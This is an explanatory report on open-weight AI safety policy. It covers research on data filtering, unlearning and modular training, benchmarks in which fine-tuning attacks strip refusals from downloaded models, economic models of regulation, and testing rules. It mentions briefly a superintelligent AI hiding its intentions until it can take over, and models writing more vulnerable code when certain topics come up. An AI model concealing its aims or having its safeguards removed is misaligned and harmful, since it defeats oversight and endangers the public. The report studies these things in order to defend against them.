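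The blogger Scott Alexander thinks governments should wait for a small disaster before they restrict open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resists preparing for threats but reacts strongly, and often too strongly, after something goes wrong. He says people who worry about AI should therefore save their political influence for dangers where reacting after the first disaster would be too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

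Alexander does not put hacking in that group. He writes that criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll was zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that killed two people would prompt a ban.

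He concedes that this could fail. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between those two points. A simple model shows how much this matters. If attempts happen at random and at a steady rate:

chance of no attempt = e^(−attempts per year × years)

Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of getting no warning is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to 22%, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions. He also expects hacking to alarm governments before then, though a ban might come too late if models that are good at biology are already public.

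Another problem with Alexander's plan is that the model that caused the first small disaster would stay in circulation even after a ban, and attackers could keep finding better ways to use it. This may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can patch their systems and use newer models themselves. But in biology, waiting is safe only if the model used in the first small attack could not also help with a much larger one.

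## Can an open-weight model be made hard to misuse?

If safeguards could survive the release of a model's weights, much of the conflict between openness and safety would disappear. Developers can already make some kinds of misuse harder, but no known method reliably stops a skilled attacker who has the weights. Safeguards added after training can usually be removed quickly. The most promising approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. This works much better for specialised knowledge such as virology than for hacking, and it fails if the user supplies the missing information.

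Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to remove a safeguard from a downloaded model. Researchers usually measure it by fine-tuning the model on harmful material and counting the steps or tokens needed to restore the unwanted ability. In each step, the training program processes a small batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights.

People share altered copies of open-weight models, so a safeguard has to be too hard to remove even for the most capable group willing to share its work.

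### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most safeguards train a model not to reveal something it knows, but data filtering removes the dangerous text before training starts. The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered the text.

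The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The researchers had used an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compile the list of terms from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need another check.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each one was to contain dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed those that scored above a set level.

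Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents, including a good deal of harmless science.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original version of this test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably fall.

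The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is useful for a hospital or small company that wants to adapt a model without making it dangerous.

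The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

They think that finding good material would be the harder part. The biology text came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, and a well-funded attacker like the one in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss might well be able to obtain it.

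The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering would work on the best models. O'Brien and colleagues used models that were weaker than other open models of the same size and had not been trained to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need much more extensive filtering. A developer might not discover that its filter had failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

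### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, and so did the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

This matters less if the person could easily find the information without a model, and more if they can find the papers but not understand them. A model that explains a difficult paper to a novice could really help them even if its training data didn't include the paper.

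Another method, circuit breaking, partly fills this gap. After the main training, the developer trains the model further so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing but ordinary text does not. Models trained this way had trouble using the biology passages in their prompts. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection against the attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

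### Training that makes safeguards costly to undo

Developers can also try to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights until they are less effective. If this worked, a model could keep its knowledge of biology and still refuse to help with a weapon after someone had tampered with the model.

Claims for such defences have often been too strong. Designers commonly report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but other researchers have broken even the best within several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason to test every defence in the same way. A designer may try only a few versions of an attack, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the settings until the attack works.

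Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying up to 40 settings for each attack. Five of the models had defences against tampering. The researchers scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to someone who wants to misuse it.

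For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR, the defence that lowered the worst score most, reduced it by only 0.12 and cut the model's accuracy on the general test from 45% to about 18%. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, the defence Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, so Booster might protect against careless fine-tuning. Against a full-strength attack, the scores with Booster and a version of TAR were still at least 0.82.

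Hossain and colleagues did not test models trained on filtered data, so their results neither confirm nor contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Stephen Casper worked on both papers. The benchmark is still good evidence against relying on refusals, because it covers several model families and the researchers did not design most of the defences they tested.

### Removing knowledge after training, or during it

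Developers can try to make a trained model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU, makes the model's internal response to text on that subject close to random and is designed to preserve its response to other text.

Unlearning often hides knowledge in a model rather than removing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best unlearning methods. A model that had lost the information could not relearn it from unrelated examples.

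Suppressing a subject while the model is still learning may work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER* at the Swiss university EPFL, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most heavily medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

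They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took for their smallest and largest models.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
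| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, while unlearning afterwards added little. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because dangerous models are likely to be much larger. Suppression made the largest model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did, but it had little effect on general subjects.

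Filtering alone failed after only 0.1 million tokens here, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. The two studies used different models and subjects, and the most important difference was in their tests. A model may quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning the facts needed to answer hard questions. The *Deep Ignorance* result is more relevant to weapons, but the contrast is a reason not to quote any one figure as the strength of filtering.

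Teaching a model falsehoods has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers with incorrect information and added the results to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with biological ideas and so better at guessing the answers.

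### Keeping risky knowledge in a separate part

Filtering has an obvious cost, because a vaccine researcher may need the same knowledge that a developer wants to keep from a terrorist. Modular training is an attempt to serve one without helping the other. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version of it at AE Studio, a software and AI research company, together with researchers at Anthropic. It works as follows:

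1. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to a risky subject, such as virology.
2. It adds a small module for each risky subject to every layer of the model, next to a large shared core.
3. General text trains the core. When the model reads virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time.
4. Before releasing the model, the developer deletes the virology module. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it has checked.

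The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With a module removed, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained on filtered data. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered model did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. One training run produced all the versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method matched filtering closely, and both removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly as the models grew.

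The modular method did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers scored each model on the subjects it was supposed to lack, where 1 meant it did as well as an ordinary model. When half the training text had no labels, filtered models scored 0.85 and modular ones 0.60. Filtering lets unlabelled virology text into the model's general training. In a modular model, the virology module has already specialised in such text and seems to absorb much of what the model learns from it.

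To test tamper resistance, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In his July statement, Amodei named this work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but Anthropic helped to produce it and the largest model tested was far smaller than Claude.

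A company that only wants to publish a safe model could filter its training data. Modular training is more attractive to a company that also wants to sell the full version. But it gives that company a new secret to protect, since anyone who stole the deleted module could put it back into the public model.

### Why biology is easier than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need specialist facts to insult someone, and it may need examples of harmful behaviour to recognise what it should refuse. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on a whole field of science than on a narrow topic within it.

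Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised enough to filter out of a model's training data, but hacking depends far more on ordinary programming. Suppose a model can check whether a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for. That skill helps both defenders who want to repair the flaw and attackers who want to exploit it. If the developer removed everything that teaches the skill, the model would write less secure code. If the developer removed only published attack instructions, the model might still work out an attack from its knowledge of programming.

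Attackers can also give the model the code of the program they want to break into. The prompt then contains much of the information the model needs, and filtering offers the least protection in that case.

Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module does not solve this problem. Removing it made their model worse at predicting cybersecurity research papers, but they did not test whether it also became worse at hacking. Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive from defensive hacking skills as an open question. These methods are therefore weakest against hacking, where open models have advanced most visibly, as Kimi K3's success on a simulated company network showed.

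### Who uses these methods?

Outsiders can't easily tell which leading open-weight developers use any of these methods. By August 2025, several large AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A company that removes a few websites and one that removes most virology material can both claim to filter their data. Even a truthful claim doesn't guarantee protection, since filtering did little to protect gpt-oss from misuse.

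The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ranks data filtering among the most durable defences, but it does not state whether Z.AI, its co-author, filters the data for its own GLM models. It describes how the company released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but it does not make the published weights harder to alter.

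Filtering adds less than 1% to the cost of computing, so that cost is a poor excuse for not doing it. The commercial risk is probably a bigger deterrent. A filter that removes too much could make a model worse at medicine or biology, and drug companies might choose a competitor's model. The developer would bear that loss, even though most of the benefit of filtering goes to the public. Modular training could reduce the loss, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most advanced models may not want the extra complexity.

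One developer's safeguards also achieve little if its rivals use none. If four companies filter their data and a fifth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, an attacker will choose the fifth. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025 for deciding which advanced models were safe to publish, so a company could release a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

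### What outside researchers contributed

This research supports the claim that people outside the largest companies can improve AI safety. EleutherAI, a non-profit, used donated chips. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so none of the current laws would have put special duties on the project. EleutherAI and its partners published their code and models but withheld the text they had filtered out, because publishing it would have given others a ready-made collection of risky material.

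Other researchers have built on those models. *Bergson* (2026) describes fine-tuning a filtered model on biology text and tracing which tokens it learned the most from. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's error on the biology test about 21 times as much as retraining without a random 10%. This method could lead to filters that remove fewer harmless documents.

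The support for open weights is more mixed. Hossain and colleagues could not have run most of their attacks without published weights. But O'Brien, Glarou, Roland and their colleagues had to train models from scratch, because filtering, suppression and modular training all happen before a model is finished. They needed computing power and public training data more than a large company's weights. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, contributed researchers and computing power to the research on modular training.

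The main argument also assumes that developers will use what outsiders discover. Training data has to be filtered before a model is trained, so outsiders can only publish a filtering method, and the company has to choose to use it in its next training run.

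## Would AI be safer if the burden fell elsewhere?

Moving the burden to the companies that host models or build on them would probably not make AI safer on its own. Weak rules for these companies can even make the final product less safe, and no such rule can cover someone who runs a private copy. Testing every sufficiently capable model, regardless of its developer's size, would cover dangerous models that the current laws miss, but only if the tests came before the developer published the weights. Public money for safety research would help alongside any of these rules.

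| Who bears the burden | Who pays | Risks it reaches | Once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers, as now | A few companies with large budgets | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | The developer reports incidents but cannot change existing copies |
| Deployers and hosts | Every business that uses or serves a model, including small ones | Harm from commercial products and public websites | The duties still apply to businesses, but private copies escape them |
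| Developers of any sufficiently capable model | Those developers, or the government if it runs the tests | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control | A failed test comes too late |
| Nobody in particular | Victims, and people whom courts hold liable | Harm that ordinary law covers | Police and courts can pursue users they identify |
| The public, through grants and computing power | Taxpayers | Faults that researchers choose to study | Research can continue and may improve later models |

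### Duties on deployers and hosts

Instead of licences, Howard proposed regulating what people do with AI. For example, a clinic might have to check a model's medical advice, and a hosting company might have to filter requests. These duties stay useful after a developer publishes its weights, because regulators can still find the clinic and the host. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Chinese models, described precautions that don't need the developer's help. It told congressional investigators that it verifies the model files and treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

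Legislators can also make deployers liable for harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a source of liability for companies that deploy modified models. Gomes concedes that liability encourages commercial companies to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Someone making malware at home, for example, has no product to withdraw and may never be identified.

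Duties on hosts would cover synthetic sexual images, the best-documented misuse of open weights, better than the current frontier laws do. But when the fault is in the model itself, shifting the work to downstream companies can be wasteful. If 1,000 startups build on one model and each spends €10,000 looking for the same fault, together they spend €10 million on a problem the original developer might have fixed once for far less.

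### When rules on downstream developers lower safety

Economic theory suggests a further problem. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that trains a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it. The original developer does some safety work, and then the downstream developer adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version:

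original developer's profit = its share × final safety − (its safety work)²

downstream developer's profit = its share × final safety − (its safety work)²

Final safety is the sum of the two companies' work. Squaring the work means that each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Each gains 0.5 from one more unit of safety, while another unit costs it twice the work it has already done. Each therefore stops at 0.25, and final safety is 0.5.

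Suppose a law requires the downstream developer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The original developer can then stop all safety work, because the downstream developer has to make up the difference or leave the market. The original developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its safety cost of 0.0625. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the law.

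| Minimum safety the law requires | Final safety | Original developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream only, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream only, 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream only, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Original developer only, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Original developer 0.50, downstream 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

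Laufer and colleagues use the 0.49 minimum and the combined rule as examples, and the other rows follow from the same formulas. They prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, a range of minimums just below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. With an equal split, that range runs from 0.375 to 0.5. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety unless it drives the companies out of the market, but it can still eliminate the downstream developer's profit, which is bad for anyone who wants to protect small companies.

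The combined rule makes the product safer and both companies richer. Without it, both would gain if each did more safety work, but neither can rely on the other to do it. Once the original developer has done its part, the downstream developer earns more by doing less than it promised. A legal minimum for each company prevents this. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both a share, setting both minimums slightly above what the companies would do anyway leaves both better off.

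A rule on the original developer alone is closest to the current laws. In this example, it raises safety but leaves that developer worse off, and a minimum safety level above about 0.68 would cause the developer to withdraw. There would then be no model for anyone to build on, which is a simple version of what critics fear. California's law sets no minimum safety level, so it is unlikely to have either effect on this scale.

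These results assume that customers value safety enough to pay for it, that everyone obeys the law, and that the cost of safety work rises faster than the amount done. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the downstream developer can add to a model's safety but not reduce it. That is reasonable for a company building a medical app, but not for a criminal who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals.

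The revenue-sharing assumption also fits closed models better than open ones. A developer that gives its weights away may receive nothing from the companies that build on them. In the model, such a developer does no safety work even without a law, so it has none to cut. The result is therefore a warning about weak rules for apps that run on paid models such as Claude or GPT. It is also a reason to doubt that regulating only how AI is used, as Howard proposed, would be enough.

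### How rules change the decision to publish weights

In a related model, the original developer chooses how open to be, from 0 for fully closed to 1 for fully open. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study laws that, like the EU's, exempt sufficiently open models from some duties. A developer below the required level of openness pays a regulatory cost. In words, the cost at which it becomes willing to open its model is:

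cost needed = required openness × (revenue lost + release costs − reputation gained − hosting costs saved)

Suppose moving from fully closed to fully open would lose a company $100 million in revenue and cost $10 million in documentation and safety work, but bring $20 million in reputation and save $5 million in hosting. The net loss is $85 million. If the law defines "open" as halfway along the scale, the company will open its model that far only to avoid a cost above $42.5 million. It would pay a smaller cost and publish nothing. If the required openness and the cost are both too high, it may not release the model at all.

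By this reasoning, the EU's exemption gives large developers only a weak incentive to release models openly. The Future Society estimated that complying with a draft of the Act would cost about €1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP, and the exemption covers only part of the final duties. The savings might persuade a developer with little revenue to lose. California's and New York's laws impose the same duties on open and closed models, so by the same reasoning they would not affect which kind a developer chooses. SB 1047's duty of care for altered copies could have discouraged open release.

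Qiu and colleagues also find that developers prefer to keep more capable models closed, since they can earn more by selling access to them. Exemptions for open models are therefore likely to affect weaker models most, and these are also less dangerous. The paper's model includes only one original developer, so it cannot show how a competitor's release might change that developer's decision about openness. It also leaves out safety, so it can show whether a rule leads to more openness but not whether the added openness makes AI safer.

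### Testing by capability

Under Amodei's proposal, ability rather than size would trigger the main duty. His July statement, published by Anthropic, calls for mandatory testing before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model's own aims go wrong). Weaker models, such as those from startups and academia, would be exempt entirely.

A test based on a model's abilities would close a gap in the current laws by covering models such as GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, earned far less than California's revenue threshold.

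Deciding which models need full tests requires some testing, so a regulator could start with a cheap first round. Suppose the first round costs €5,000 per model and the full tests cost €1 million. If 100 developers each submit a model and eight models go on to the full tests, the total is €8.5 million, compared with €100 million for fully testing every model. For open-weight models, both rounds should use a copy with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

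Amodei doesn't say who should pay for the tests. If developers did, a small company with an unusually capable model could have to pay for tests that a size threshold would exempt it from. A startup with €5 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on the full tests. The government could avoid this by running the tests itself or paying for small developers' tests.

He also says testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Without that cooperation, an American law would delay American models while leaving Chinese developers free to publish theirs. Congress could stop American hosts from offering untested models, but Amodei's objection to a ban also applies here, and attackers could download a copy from abroad.

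The Trump administration adopted part of this idea and rejected the rest. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. It lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August officials told American AI companies that the programme would not test Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, citing American press reports, says the programme also excludes American open-weight models and covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. Officials could still review an open model later if its abilities rose sharply.

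The programme therefore selects closed models by ability but exempts open ones, however capable they are. The government can still learn from tests of closed models what open models may do a few months later. Officials also don't need a developer's permission to test published weights, as CAISI showed when it downloaded GLM-5.2. But the main reason to test a model that nobody can recall is to be able to delay its release, and once the weights are published it is too late to do that.

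Outsiders can't judge how well the programme defines "state-of-the-art". The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### No special duties

Without special duties, companies would still face criminal law, contracts and lawsuits. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has defended a light approach, saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted, according to The Straits Times. AI does change quickly, but this is a weaker objection to a duty to report incidents, which does not depend on how a model works.

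This option would put more of the burden on victims, who would have to show who harmed them and how. That is especially hard when the harm involves a private copy of a model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies without rules also do less safety work than would be best for both of them.

Repealing the American state laws would have little effect on model weights that are already public, since those laws don't require anyone to monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. The main loss would be information that outside researchers cannot get from a model's weights, such as large developers' safety frameworks and reports of incidents inside the companies.

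### Public support for open safety work

Governments could also pay for safety research directly. Some projects are cheap by government standards. Training one of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the run would take about 16,000 chip-hours and cost about $48,000. A $10 million fund could pay for about 200 such runs, though not the researchers' salaries. Legal protection for good-faith testing, which Longpre and colleagues proposed, would cost even less.

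This kind of support does more to address the barriers outside researchers face than repealing a safety law would. But a grant cannot make a company use the researchers' findings or stop it from publishing a dangerous model. Research support therefore complements a testing duty but does not replace it.

Supporting open models does not necessarily mean supporting safety. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill that had advanced in Congress by early September 2026, focuses instead on promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it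 seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. A more relevant objection for safety is that wider use of American open models would not by itself make them harder to misuse.

Leading laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that a laboratory accepting this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories would lose some revenue, and startups would get a more predictable supply of models.

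The institute admits that few models may be suitable. They have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model in time. The trade would work better if a laboratory could miss a release without penalty whenever a model failed its evaluation.

### Do restrictions push users towards foreign models?

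Gomes argues that restricting access to open weights may move risk instead of reducing it. He expects people without a supervised alternative to use unofficial tools, depend on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI.

His evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling and the survey show that people evade restrictions on chips and workplace software. None of this evidence shows how many people would switch models after a restriction on open weights, and it is even less relevant to reporting duties, which don't take a model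 away from anyone.

Americans already use many Chinese models without any such restriction. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes this figure from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. The figure covers only use through OpenRouter, so it leaves out models that companies run on their own hardware and access that they buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

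The timing suggests that state safety laws did not start the shift to Chinese models. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter worldwide was 1.2% in late 2024 and approached 30% at times during 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The House investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

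In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, members of Andreessen Horowitz argue that earlier proposals such as SB 1047 discouraged American developers from publishing weights and let Chinese companies fill the gap. No American law restricted open weights at the time, though fear of a future law could have had that effect. The price difference and the companies' own commercial motives would also explain much of what happened.

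The displacement argument is more convincing as a warning about future rules. Many American companies already know how to use Chinese models, so they could switch quickly if a law led American developers to stop publishing theirs. The switch might make their products less safe. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet. The consulting firm Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. The institute adds that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor.

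Use of a foreign model can also be monitored. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Those providers can monitor requests and respond to a court order. A ban on Chinese models could end that arrangement without affecting private copies. The House report calls for a narrower ban, covering federal systems and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

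Gomes would rather keep weights open and put some of the burden on chipmakers. New chips would keep tamper-proof records of large training runs and lose some of their abilities if they did not check in regularly with an oversight body. This is one of the few proposals that could affect weights after publication. But older chips would stay in use for years, and small models can run on an ordinary computer. The system would therefore mainly help control large models and would have little effect on the small ones that people commonly strip of safeguards.

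### A few suppliers or many

Regulators can inspect five companies more easily than 500. They can also ask five companies to delay a release or share a warning, although competition law may limit what the companies agree among themselves. But customers then depend on those few companies and on how the government treats them.

When an export-control order suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that relied on the models for defence lost access because of a decision they had no part in. But the order also stopped Anthropic from supplying a model with a known jailbreak while the company trained a better filter. If Anthropic had published the weights, both defenders and people using the jailbreak could have continued their work.

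A simple calculation helps to compare these risks. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a suspension in a given year, and each also has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model. If the suppliers' problems are unrelated:

chance that every supplier is suspended = 0.05^n

chance that at least one publishes a dangerous model = 1 − 0.95^n

Here n is the number of suppliers. With one supplier, the chance of losing it and the chance of a dangerous release are both 5%. With three, the chance of losing them all falls to about 0.01%, but the chance of a dangerous release rises to 14%. With 50, the chance of a dangerous release is 92%, and customers are hardly better protected against a suspension than with three.

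A handful of suppliers comes out best in the calculation, ahead of one or 50, but the numbers are invented and the result depends on the assumptions. A government order could affect several suppliers at once, which would make three suppliers less reliable than the calculation implies. Safety tests could lower each developer's chance of a dangerous release, which would make a larger number of developers more acceptable. The calculation also leaves out Howard's concern that a few companies could gain too much power, a risk that more competition would reduce.
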